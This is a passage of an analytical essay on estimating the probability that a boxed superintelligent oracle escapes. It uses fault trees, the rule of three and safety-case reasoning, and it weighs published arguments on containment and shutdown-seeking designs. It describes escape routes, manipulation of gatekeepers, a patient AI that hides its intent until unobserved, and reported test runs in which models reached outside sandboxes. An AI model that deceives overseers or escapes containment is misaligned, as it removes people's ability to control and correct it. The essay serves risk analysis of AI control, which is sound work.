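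The human errors are more likely than the rates to carry over to an oracle. Its builders could also misunderstand a contractor about whether a connection is open, put their least tested software at the boundary, or let a run continue after an alert. A simpler box would give them fewer chances to make these mistakes and make the remaining ones easier to find.

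## How to put a probability on containment

No published failure rate applies directly to a boxed oracle, so anyone who wants a probability of containment has to estimate it. The methods come from fields like nuclear engineering, medicine and particle physics, where people also have to judge the risk of disasters that have rarely or never happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, reports no consensus on how best to apply such methods to AI.

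### Adding up the routes

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study that used *fault trees* to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster. A fault tree starts from the disaster and works back to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate joins failures when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins failures that must happen together.

The main routes out of a box are software, physics and people, and they meet at an OR gate, since one is enough. Suppose, purely for illustration, that over a year the chance of escape is 2% through software, 0.1% through physics and 5% through people. Then

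P(escape) ≤ 2% + 0.1% + 5% = 7.1%.

The sum is an upper limit because it counts any year with two kinds of escape twice. The true figure is at least 5%, the largest of the three. If the routes were independent, it would be 1 − (0.98 × 0.999 × 0.95), or about 7.0%. At this step, whether the routes are independent matters much less than which one is largest. Perfect shielding against every physical signal would lower the total by only 0.1 percentage points.

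The sum leaves out any route that nobody listed. Jackson and colleagues point out that fault trees suit reactors because engineers can specify in advance how a reactor might fail, and that nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI in an open-ended environment. A narrow output makes the list shorter and easier to check, but the designers still need to add some probability for routes they have missed.

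### When one cause weakens every barrier

Each route usually has several barriers. An AI might get out through software only if the sandbox has a hole, the monitor misses the attempt and the staff ignore the alert. An AND gate combines these failures, and their joint probability depends heavily on whether they are independent.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give an extreme example in which ten safety techniques each have a 10% chance of failing, and disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 10%, the same as with a single technique. The paper is about ways to train AI systems to behave well, but the same arithmetic applies to a sandbox.

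Haste can make barriers fail together. Suppose, again for illustration, that a box has three barriers and that one project in ten is rushed. In a careful project each barrier has a 1% chance of failing, and in a rushed one 30%. Averaged over all projects, each barrier fails 3.9% of the time. An analyst who multiplies 3.9% by itself three times will report a chance of about one in 17,000 that all three fail. The correct calculation is

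0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.3³ ≈ 0.27%,

which is about one in 370. Almost all of that comes from the rushed projects. Haste also raises the figures for the separate routes, because a hurried team is more likely to leave a connection open and a hurried gatekeeper is more likely to approve something without reading it.

People can be much more likely to make mistakes when they are hurried than when they are careful. *Modeling Logical Interdependencies*, an analysis of how people carry out safety rules, assigns a 24% chance of human error to an emergency advisory that several agencies must coordinate under time pressure and stress. It treats any chance of error above 0.1% as more than routine. These figures are model inputs, not counts of real mistakes.

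Dung and Mai's list of shared causes of failure includes an unwillingness to pay for safety, a sudden jump in what AI can do, and an AI that pretends to be well-behaved until it can act freely. They compared seven training techniques against seven such causes and found that the three cheapest techniques were vulnerable to almost all the same ones. Any of these causes could also weaken a sandbox, its monitor and its gatekeepers at once. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that systems built on the same model can make correlated errors, so two monitors that use one model may miss the same escape attempt.

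An analyst can deal with a known common cause by estimating the careful and the rushed cases separately and weighting them, as in the calculation above. *Bayesian networks* do this on a larger scale, with a diagram in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. Jackson and colleagues note that experts struggle to give well-calibrated numbers for these networks.

### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

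Suppose the engineers have done all this and conclude that the chance of escape is one in a million. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, nobody should take such a figure at face value. It is the chance of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*, and the argument might contain a mistake. The full probability is

P(escape) = P(escape | sound) × P(sound) + P(escape | unsound) × P(unsound).

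For illustration, let the argument have a 95% chance of being sound, and let the chance of escape be 20% if it is unsound. Then

P(escape) = 0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 1%.

That is ten thousand times the engineers' figure, and almost all of it comes from the second term. If they improved the box until their calculation gave one in a billion, the answer would still be 1%. If they instead had the argument checked until it was 99.9% likely to be sound, the answer would fall to about 0.02%.

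Ord and colleagues write that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculation. The theory is the general background, such as the laws of physics, and the model applies that theory to the case at hand.

| Part | A past failure | What it might be for a box |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heat | An unknown physical effect carries a signal |
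| Model | The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because its designers had left out a reaction | A connection that everyone believes is closed is open |
| Calculation | A Mars spacecraft was lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units | The program that checks a proof has a bug |

If calculation errors are independent of the other two,

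P(sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct).

If the three factors are, for illustration, 99.9%, 96% and 99%, their product is about 95%. The disagreement between Cohen and his critic about unknown physics was in effect about the first factor. The incidents at Anthropic were failures of the kind the second factor covers.

Scientific papers provide some evidence about how often arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher. A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

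Long arguments are especially likely to contain errors. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in the United States, physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to estimate the chance that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the Earth. They put the chance at less than two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the risk they calculated. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the fact that the Earth had survived natural collisions, but nobody would be here to notice if the Earth hadn't survived.

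AI developers have started to write arguments of this kind, called safety cases. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that they usually make a yes-or-no claim, which leaves decision-makers unsure how confident to be in it. The paper recommends stating that confidence as a probability, partly because this shows developers which doubts matter most. METR (2026), an outside reviewer, examined Anthropic's case that its models posed very little catastrophic risk by automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. One verdict on a different risk doesn't give a failure rate, but it does suggest that 95% isn't too harsh a figure for a new safety argument that no outsider has checked.

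### Where a figure like 20% could come from

An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion. When Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the collider argument, they found a risk below one in a trillion per year. The chance of escape if the argument for containment is flawed therefore needs its own estimate, and Ord and colleagues concede that this term is usually the hardest to work out.

One way to estimate the probability of escape is to ask how likely escape would have seemed if nobody had written the safety argument. Another is to break the probability into parts. A flaw leads to an escape only if it opens a real way out, the AI tries to leave, and the AI finds the opening and gets through before anyone closes it. If the chances of these were, for example, 50%, 50% and 80%, a flaw would have a 20% chance of leading to an escape.

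In Anthropic's Siren test, the newest models reached outside the sandbox or tried to in 21–32% of tempting scenarios, which is some evidence about the later parts. If a very capable AI wants to get out, the last two parts could both be close to 1, which would raise the product to about 50%. If the box outputs only a verdict on a proof, the AI couldn't use most flaws, and the product might be well under 1%.

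The next table shows how much the answer depends on these judgements. All the inputs are illustrative, and the calculated risk is one in a million throughout.

| Chance the argument is sound | Escape 1% likely if unsound | 20% likely | 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05% | 1% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.02% | 0.08% |

A second argument can reduce the risk further if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three arguments against a disaster caused by black holes. Tiny black holes should evaporate. If they didn't, the ones that collisions make should keep their electric charge, which would make them harmless. If that were also wrong, the dangerous kinds would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. If a box has two independent safety arguments, each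 95% likely to be sound, the chance that both are flawed is 0.25%. If the AI has a 20% chance of escaping when both are flawed, the chance of both being flawed and the AI escaping is 0.05%. But if both arguments relied on the same wiring diagram, one error in the diagram could invalidate both.

If a calculation puts the risk at one in a million, a flaw in it could mean that the true risk is much higher, but only very slightly lower. With a moderate estimate, the true risk could just as easily be lower. Ord and colleagues also argue that the method doesn't forbid everything. Nobody can be completely sure that dropping a pencil won't end the world, but *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. This argument doesn't apply to running an AI in a box, because there are plausible ways for an AI to escape once it is switched on, and none if nobody has built it.

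They also apply the method to their own paper. In one of their examples, allowing for flaws raises a risk from one in a billion to one in a million. Someone who is 90% sure the method is mistaken should still put the risk at about one in ten million, a hundred times the original figure.

### What a clean record can show

A box that has run for a long time without an escape provides another kind of evidence. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the *rule of three* to surgeons reporting operations with no deaths or complications. If something has not happened in *n* cases, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

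The rule follows from asking how high the rate *p* could be before a clean record became a surprise. The chance of *n* clean sessions in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

Suppose a box has had 3,000 sessions without an escape. The limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1% per session. That sounds small, but at that rate the chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000 sessions is

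1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

So even after 3,000 clean sessions, an escape in the next 1,000 could still be more likely than not. To be confident that the risk over 1,000 sessions is no more than about 1%, the owners would need to show that the risk per session is at most one in 100,000. That would take 300,000 clean sessions, or 41 years at twenty a day. Since a clean record alone can't support a very low probability in any reasonable time, the owners have to base low estimates mostly on arguments about the box.

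The 63% is based on the worst rate that the record allows, so it isn't a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much a worst-case figure can differ from a best guess. Their example is a new dye for medical scans that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, but an older dye was known to cause reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Assuming that the new dye was probably similar, they got a best estimate of 0.022% and an upper limit of 0.11%.

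Unlike the dye, the box has no older version to compare it with, so the starting assumption about its escape rate matters a lot. After 3,000 sessions without an escape, someone who began by treating every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely should expect a 25% chance of at least one escape in the next 1,000. Another standard assumption, which puts more weight on rates near 0 and near 100%, gives about 13%. Statisticians have called both assumptions neutral.

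Using the upper limit to be cautious can also backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The chance that she had the disorder came out at 1.8% using the rule of three's upper limit for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using a best estimate. Similarly, staff who assume a cautiously high false-alarm rate for a tripwire on an AI's box will take a real alarm less seriously than they should.

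*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* describes the related mistake of adding several of these limits together. If no escape by any route has happened in 3,000 sessions, the limit for all routes combined is still 0.1%. An analyst who gives software, physics and people 0.1% each and adds them gets 0.3%, which is more pessimistic than the evidence requires.

All of this assumes that someone would have noticed an escape. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises asking how thoroughly and for how long a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If the staff would notice only half of all escapes, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. Anthropic knew of no escapes in its 141,006 test runs before it searched them, so the rule of three would have given a limit of one in 47,000. The search found escapes at twice that rate.

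### An AI that improves or waits

The rule of three also assumes that the chance of escape is the same in every session. A new version of the AI breaks this assumption, since sessions with the old version are weak evidence of what the new one can do. If only the last 500 of the 3,000 sessions used the current model, the limit for that model is 0.6% per session, not 0.1%. On SandboxEscapeBench, the hardest tasks went from no successes to some within about two months. The chance of escape can also rise without an upgrade if the AI can keep notes between sessions and learn from its failed attempts.

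An AI that waits is harder to deal with. Suppose, for illustration, that there are three possibilities before the box is first used:

| Kind of AI | Chance at the start | Chance of 3,000 clean sessions | Chance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never tries to leave | 80% | 100% | 88.4% |
| Escapes in 0.1% of sessions | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Waits for a better opportunity | 10% | 100% | 11.0% |

The clean record is strong evidence against the AI that tries at random. It doesn't help distinguish the harmless AI from the patient one, because both would have produced the same record. The patient AI even becomes slightly more likely, because the one that tries at random becomes much less likely. Another 3,000 clean sessions would barely change these probabilities.

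A long period without an incident suggests that a hazard is unlikely if it occurs at random, as with a faulty valve, but this reasoning fails for an adversary who chooses when to act. In a column on computer security, Geer (2015) describes members of the public applying it to warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack. They reason that an attack would have happened by now if it were likely, and that each quiet day makes one less likely ever to happen. A test like Siren can provide better evidence, but only if the AI doesn't recognise it as a test.

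### Very small and very large probabilities

Any final probability should be checked against how often people are right when they are that confident. In experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who gave a one in 100,000 chance of being wrong were wrong about 15% of the time. Those who gave one in a million were wrong about 5% of the time, which is 50,000 times too often. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, a textbook, notes that general-knowledge questions seem to produce more overconfidence than other kinds of judgement, so engineers may be less overconfident than this.

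According to the same book, expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence, and all of them regularly find out whether they were right. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that when American forecasters put the chance of rain at 70%, it rains 70% of the time. Someone who estimates the chance that a superintelligence will escape gets no such feedback. People who run sandboxes could get some feedback on smaller questions, for example by predicting whether a hired team will break in this month and tracking how their predictions turn out.

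It isn't clear whose estimates to prefer in the meantime. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them proven forecasters and others experts in fields such as AI or pandemics. The two groups did about equally well on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

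Tiny probabilities are sometimes justified. We can say that a lottery ticket has less than a one in a million chance of winning because the rules fix the number of tickets, and people have run many lotteries. To support a similar claim about an AI escaping its box, we would need a record of a million safety arguments, each as good as the one on offer, of which only one was wrong about whether the AI stayed inside. Nobody has a record remotely like that. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses a more extreme figure from the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of a chance below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would create a disastrous black hole. A number like that may correctly describe what the physics implies, but the chance that it is wrong is far larger than 10^−40.

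The same test applies to someone who is 99.99% sure that an AI will escape. That conclusion also rests on an argument, such as that the AI will try to leave, that a route exists and that the AI will find it. If the argument is 90% likely to be sound, and escape is 50% likely if it isn't, the estimate falls to about 95%. As with the lottery, repetition can justify an extreme figure. If a box has a 0.1% chance of failing in each session, the chance that it will fail at least once in 10,000 sessions is above 99.99%. That figure depends on whether the 0.1% is right and stays constant.

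### The objection that the numbers are invented

Many people distrust this exercise because the 95% and the 20% in the example above don't come from experiments, and a formula can make a guess look like a measurement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay about risk and public debate, considers the objection that engineers could give real probabilities for the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, while nobody can for AI. It argues that the difference is one of degree, because no one had run large statistical trials on the shuttle either, and experts in risk management routinely have to turn rough judgements into numbers. The essay holds that there is no alternative when a choice is unavoidable and doing nothing is one of the options.

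A decision about a box implies a probability even if nobody writes one down. If running the box brings a benefit *B* and an escape would cause a loss *L*, then running it is worthwhile on average only if

P(escape) < *B* / *L*.

Suppose the owners think an escape would be 10,000 times as bad as the work is good. If they run the box anyway, they are acting as though the chance of escape is below 0.01%. We can't tell from their decision whether they think the chance is 0.009% or one in a billion, but they can't consistently run the box and claim to have no idea how likely an escape is.

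Some decisions don't require a probability of containment. Jackson and colleagues describe a tradition, drawn from the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, of treating certain risks as intolerable and banning them without weighing them against any benefits. A government could ban boxed superintelligence on those grounds without estimating the chance of escape. But if an owner sought an exemption for an especially secure box, the government would have to consider that chance.

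The objection is right about precision, since nobody can tell a 20% chance of escape from a 25% one, and a single figure hides this. Jackson and colleagues describe a method for AI that places each risk in a broad band and records the assumptions behind it, which conveys the uncertainty better than a precise figure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and therefore asks researchers to try to quantify how likely each promising control method is to succeed.

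Describing a risk in words is no safer than giving a rough number, because readers can interpret the words very differently. Anthropic has described the risk of sabotage by two of its models as "very low but not negligible", in a report that METR (2025) reviewed. One reader might take such a phrase to mean 1%, and another might take it to mean one in a million. Owners who think an escape would be 10,000 times as bad as the work is good have reason to switch the box off if the risk is 1%, but to run it if the risk is one in a million.

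## The case for a low estimate and the case for a high one

People who are nearly sure that a box will fail usually start from a general argument about what a much smarter mind can do, and people who are nearly sure that it will hold usually start from one about what no mind can do. They rarely reach their view by adding up the escape routes through software, physics and people. Both arguments are good, but they often apply to different kinds of box.

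### The argument that a box will fail

The case for a low estimate has four premises:

1. A box is useful only if the AI inside can affect the world through its answers.
2. Almost every part of the real world offers a smarter mind options that people can't list in advance.
3. The designers have to close every route, while the AI needs only one.
4. The AI keeps improving and the box has to hold indefinitely, so even a small chance of failure adds up.

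If all four claims are true, a sandbox useful enough to be worth having will probably fail eventually. None of the claims depends on a particular escape route, so stronger isolation or better-trained gatekeepers wouldn't solve the problem.

### Whether a useful box can be safe

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the first premise in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that an AI would be "safe, but useless" if its computers were buried in a dozen metres of concrete and nobody was allowed near them. They then imagine an AI that may talk to one person, Alice, who will build the new technology it invents. Alice will have to do many things she doesn't understand, so the AI can act in the world through her. The invention itself could cause harm, even if Alice isn't gullible and doesn't release anything.

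The best objection is that usefulness and danger both come in degrees. An AI could be more useful than a buried computer without causing a technological revolution, for example by giving answers that people can check, such as formal proofs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the builders of superintelligence want feats no human could achieve. Verifying that such an invention does only what it should would be like inspecting a machine built by aliens who had a strong incentive to trick you.

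That reply is convincing for inventions nobody understands, but it doesn't apply to an owner who is content with checkable answers. The premise is also about broad containment, and Alice's AI might never leave its computer.

Waiting to read the answers until the AI is switched off may not keep it contained. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer points out that the AI might design its work to trick people into running the AI again outside the sandbox. An AI that cares only about what happens while it is running could still do this if it thought someone might read the answers before it was switched off.

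### Options that nobody can list

The second premise comes from *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015), which calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds or make sharp predictions about what it can do. A strong chess program is cognitively uncontainable to a beginner within the game. But the beginner knows that the program won't knock over the board, so it is easy to contain in the wider world.

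The gap can be much larger than in chess. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would understand a plan to run river water over nearby surfaces, but wouldn't recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because they wouldn't know the facts that make it work.

A domain is *rich* if its known rules don't let us easily set firm limits on what could happen there. The Alignment Forum entry *rich domain* gives a spectrum that runs from tic-tac-toe as pure logic, through logical chess and Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet, to the real world. Tic-tac-toe appears twice because a real-world player can do more than mark squares.

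Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* claims that nearly all real problems are rich, or might be for all we know, because most things in the world are entangled with many others. A real chess player, for example, could annoy the opponent, bribe the referees or switch pieces while nobody is looking. Since "almost all" and "might be" are vague, the entry restates the claim as a probability, arguing that people should give every superintelligence at least a one in three chance of being cognitively uncontainable if its options are more complicated than those of a provability oracle, which can only submit proofs to a checker. The entry is unfinished and records no dissent from readers.

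One in three is the minimum chance that the AI is uncontainable, not the chance that it escapes. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncontainable AI has a 30% chance of escaping and a containable one has a 1% chance. If the AI has a one in three chance of being uncontainable, the total chance of escape is about 11%. If it has a 95% chance of being uncontainable, and a 90% chance of escaping if so, the total is about 86%. The low estimate needs figures like the first set, and the entry doesn't argue for them.

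The author's own notes suggest a strong objection. A pebble thrown on Earth has a gravitational influence on the Moon, but this seems useless to an AI because it couldn't isolate any effect it could control. A domain can therefore have many connections but offer few options. According to the same notes, researchers would have to constrain an oracle so drastically that its domain becomes narrow, and be sure enough of this to proceed.

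Arbital replies that a design relying on such an exception violates the *Omni Test*, which asks whether an AI would still be safe if it suddenly became all-knowing and all-powerful. No box can pass that test, since an all-powerful AI could leave any box. But people use a box because they don't trust the AI with unlimited power, so they can't infer from a failed test how likely the box is to hold.

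### One open route among many closed ones

The third premise follows from the assumption that the AI will look for mistakes. *rich domain* recommends assuming that a smarter intelligence could exploit "the tiniest loophole in our reasoning" about safety. If a box has 50 possible routes out, and each independently has a 99% chance of being closed, the chance that all 50 are closed is about 61%.

However, designers can reduce the number of routes by removing hardware and restricting the output. With ten routes, the same reliability per route gives a 90% chance that all of them stay closed. The asymmetry can also reverse if several barriers stand one behind another, because the defenders then need only one to hold. A failed attempt may also alert them to the AI's efforts to escape.

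Defenders of the premise can reply that barriers often fail together and that staff may not act on a warning, as happened at OpenAI.

The argument for a low estimate also assumes that a way out exists. Some people reason that a superintelligence would find a way out that they can't see, because it is smarter. Intelligence makes an AI better at finding an opening but can't guarantee that there is one. The possibility of an unseen opening is a good reason not to rely on a box, but it doesn't show that the chance of containment succeeding is as low as 1%.

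### Yampolskiy's perpetual safety machine

The fourth premise comes from Yampolskiy (2020), who concludes in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI and that restricting what it can do is at best a temporary measure. This conclusion is about the hardest case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself. Yampolskiy accepts that people can fully control a program that only plays tic-tac-toe.

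*Why They Disagree* (2025), which analyses differences of opinion about AI risk, breaks a podcast version of the argument into premises. The main ones are:

- AI systems will keep improving, eventually modify themselves, and interact with malevolent people.
- Permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs for a hundred years or more, which no complex software has achieved.
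- Formal verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that modifies itself.
- A self-modifying system can store parts of its code outside itself, which makes guarantees about it impossible to maintain.
- People get no second chance after an existential catastrophe.

Yampolskiy compares the goal to a perpetual motion machine. In a September interview with the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he argued that boxing leaks information once people observe an advanced AI, and that the AI can use this to manipulate them or find flaws. He concluded that nobody can contain such a system in the long term while inspecting its outputs, though boxing "buys you time". He also warned that an AI may already be able to escape while people are testing it.

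The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds, because physical laws forbid perpetual motion but no known law forbids a secure box. The claim about bugs rests on experience, and most bugs don't give the system a way out. The claim about storing code outside the box assumes the system can already write to the outside world, which a box is supposed to prevent.

Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling something impossible is a claim about every approach anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample refutes it. Yudkowsky was discussing AI with good aims, but his reasoning also applies to containing an AI. Yampolskiy agrees that people should study a problem in detail before giving up on it, and says he has.

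A small yearly risk of escape also adds up to near-certain failure only if it doesn't shrink fast enough. If the risk were 1% in the first year and halved every year, the total would never exceed 2%. Yampolskiy would reply that we should expect the risk to grow, because the AI keeps improving. Owners could avoid this by boxing a fixed system and switching it off after an agreed number of questions. They would then no longer be attempting the permanent control that he thinks is impossible.

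### The argument that a box will hold

The case for a high estimate also has four premises:

1. Intelligence can't use a channel that doesn't exist.
2. Some events are unpredictable to any mind, and an AI planning from inside a box depends heavily on prediction.
3. The designers choose the box and can make it as narrow as the job allows.
4. The AI can have a goal that makes it stop as soon as it gets out of an inner box.

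The last premise is an optional safeguard, and the others can support a high estimate without it.

### Actions that the AI cannot take

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, give the missing-channel argument a mathematical form. They prove something about the software that stands between an AI agent and the world, so they don't need to know how the agent will behave. The method works as follows:

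1. The software accepts only actions of certain types, such as reading a file or calling a tool.
2. The designers write a policy, Π, that specifies which effects are allowed.
3. The proof treats the AI as a source that may choose any of the available actions at any time, for any reason.
4. A proof checker confirms that the software obeys the policy whatever the AI chooses.

In symbols, every step has to satisfy

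Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′),

where *s* is the state before the step, *a* is the AI's action, *e* is the resulting effect and *s*′ is the state afterwards. Since the proof covers every sequence of actions, it already covers the cleverest one. A more intelligent AI gains nothing within these limits.

Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building AI agents, using four types of action. The policy let an agent read files only in its own workspace, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. The checker took at most 2.5 seconds per path through the program.

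The main objection is that the guarantee holds only if every effect the AI has on the outside world passes through this software. Moon and Varshney exclude operating system flaws, hardware faults and side channels. They also exclude deception and manipulation, because the proof does not account for the meaning of what the AI writes. The AI could therefore obey the policy and still persuade its gatekeeper to release it.

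The policy itself can also be wrong. The researchers used AI models to write the formal specification, and in one set-up the models left a field empty because it didn't fit the program. This made the rule about that field trivially true, so it passed all the checks without protecting anything.

Moon and Varshney reply that the remaining assumptions concern fixed software, which people can keep improving, and don't become less true as AI becomes more capable. Greater capability doesn't affect whether a flaw exists, but it makes the AI more likely to find it. The premise is therefore most convincing for a simple box with little code and hardware to check. It also depends on the designers' choices, since giving the agent a general-purpose command line would remove most of the protection.

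### What even a superintelligence cannot predict

The argument from prediction is about limits on the AI itself. Heninger and Johnson, in *superintelligence is not omniscience*, use chaos theory to argue that some abilities have a ceiling. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially. If an initial error ε doubles every *d* days, it reaches a size Δ that ruins the forecast after

*d* × log₂(Δ / ε) days.

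How far ahead a system can be predicted grows only with the logarithm of measurement accuracy, so better measurements extend a forecast surprisingly little. If errors double every two days, each tenfold improvement in accuracy adds only about 6.6 days. Weather simulations become worse than guessing from historical averages after about ten days. Some uncertainty at the scale of atoms is unavoidable, so even unlimited intelligence couldn't extend forecasts indefinitely.

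Heninger and Johnson think this may apply to people. Individual neurons and small neural networks in the brain can behave chaotically, though nobody has settled how much this affects the whole brain. If some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable, a superintelligence would find it harder to control a person precisely over the long term.

Several commenters objected that an intelligent agent doesn't have to predict everything. An expert pinball player keeps the ball where it is easy to control, and people prepare for whatever weather comes. An AI could likewise choose a plan that works however the unpredictable details turn out. One commenter added that people already manipulate each other very successfully without being superintelligent.

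A good reply is that steering requires feedback. Another commenter argued that control over a chaotic system lasts only as long as you keep intervening, so a weakly superintelligent AI might lose its influence over someone who went on a nature retreat. A box can restrict feedback much more than ordinary life does. An AI that answers one question and then shuts down can't see how people react, so it can't adjust.

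Limits on how well an AI can predict people therefore make elaborate plans that depend on many human decisions less likely to work, but they do much less to prevent a simple plan, such as giving a plausible answer that most gatekeepers would act on. A long conversation also gives the AI much of the feedback that the argument from limited prediction assumes it lacks.

### How much the designers can choose

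Designers can decide what the AI is for, what it learns and how long it runs, and they can combine many safeguards. *Catching Treacherous Turn* lists more than 50 in a scheme based on those used at nuclear power plants. The first level is a fail-safe design for the AI, followed by limits on its capabilities, isolation from the outside world and, as a last hope, measures to stop an AI that has escaped. The paper concludes that these safeguards could give "a relatively high probability" of containing a human-level AI but might not be enough for a superintelligence.

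However, designers can control only what they know about, which is again a problem in rich domains. The paper calls its measures mutually independent, but one rushed project or careless owner could weaken many of them. Designers who doubt that they have listed everything they need to control can narrow the AI's task until the list is short, for example by accepting only checked proofs. This works as long as someone is willing to pay for such a limited AI.

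### An AI that wants to be switched off

Most discussions of boxing assume that a capable AI will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its goals afterwards. Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* proposes making shutdown the AI's main goal and helping its users its second. The paper appeared at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

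The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, a deliberately weak inner one and an outer one made as strong as possible. An off switch sits between them. An AI with modest abilities can't reach the switch, so it does useful work instead, while one with dangerous abilities escapes the inner sandbox, presses the switch and shuts down.

Every dangerous ability has to give the AI a quick way to reach the switch that shuts it down. For open web access, the designers could set up a website that shuts the AI down if it causes a single visit. An AI that gained web access, directly or through a person, would use it to make that visit. For manipulation, the designers could let the AI reach the switch by solving puzzles about how other minds work, provided that the puzzles are easier than manipulating a real user.

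Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers would never create a dangerous AI if four assumptions held for every dangerous level of capability:

- Some lower level of capability is enough to get out of the inner sandbox.
- The developers test an AI between those two levels before trying anything stronger.
- That AI gets out immediately and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop creating stronger AI.

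If each of the four assumptions had, for illustration, an independent 80% chance of holding, all four would hold only 41% of the time. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and gives reasons to doubt each of them. Developers might overlook a dangerous ability, or capability might jump past the tested range. Training might produce an AI with a different goal. Even an AI with the right goal might first make large changes in the world to ensure that its shutdown succeeds, or to help similar AIs shut down. Developers tempted by the benefits might strengthen the inner sandbox and try again.

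The proposal could also create a new danger if it worked well for too long, because people might come to depend on the AI for their survival before it reached the switch.

Conitzer replies that developers can use the shutdown goal alongside every other safeguard. Even if developers overlooked one of a dangerous AI's abilities, the AI might reach the switch through another that they had anticipated. The proposal is therefore a reasonable backup, but it can't support a high estimate alone. The outer sandbox still lets the AI send messages to people, which limits how secure it can be.

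### Published estimates

Few people have published a numerical estimate of how likely containment is to succeed. None of the estimates in the table specifies all four of the AI, the sandbox, the time period and what counts as success.

| Source | Date | AI | Box | Success | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | — | A superintelligence with more options than a provability oracle | Any | People can foresee the range of its strategies | At most two in three |
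| LessWrong | September 2020 | AGI | Isolation with limited communication | It stays boxed in the long term | Not likely |
| *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy* | December 2022 | AI trained on carefully chosen data | Deterministic sandbox | It learns nothing from side channels | 100% |
| Yampolskiy, in The Great Simplification | September 2026 | General superintelligence | Any means of control | Control never fails | Effectively zero |
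| *Catching Treacherous Turn* | — | Human-level AI | More than 50 safeguards | The AI stays contained | "Relatively high" |

The most extreme figures are close to statements of principle. When the host of The Great Simplification asked Yampolskiy about his widely reported view that AI has a more than 99% chance of causing human extinction, Yampolskiy said that the number represents the impossibility of building a controlled superintelligence, and that the individual nines don't correspond to properties of a model. The 100% in the table is about information getting into a sandbox, so it isn't comparable to his estimate of zero.

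Other forecasts cover related outcomes. Wei Dai's figure of more than 90% was for manipulation by BoMAI, the AI in a sealed room, and didn't imply that the AI would get out. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, considers how likely an AI is to gain full control of its own servers. That forecast is part of AI 2027, a scenario about companies racing to build advanced AI, and the AI in it is not a boxed oracle.

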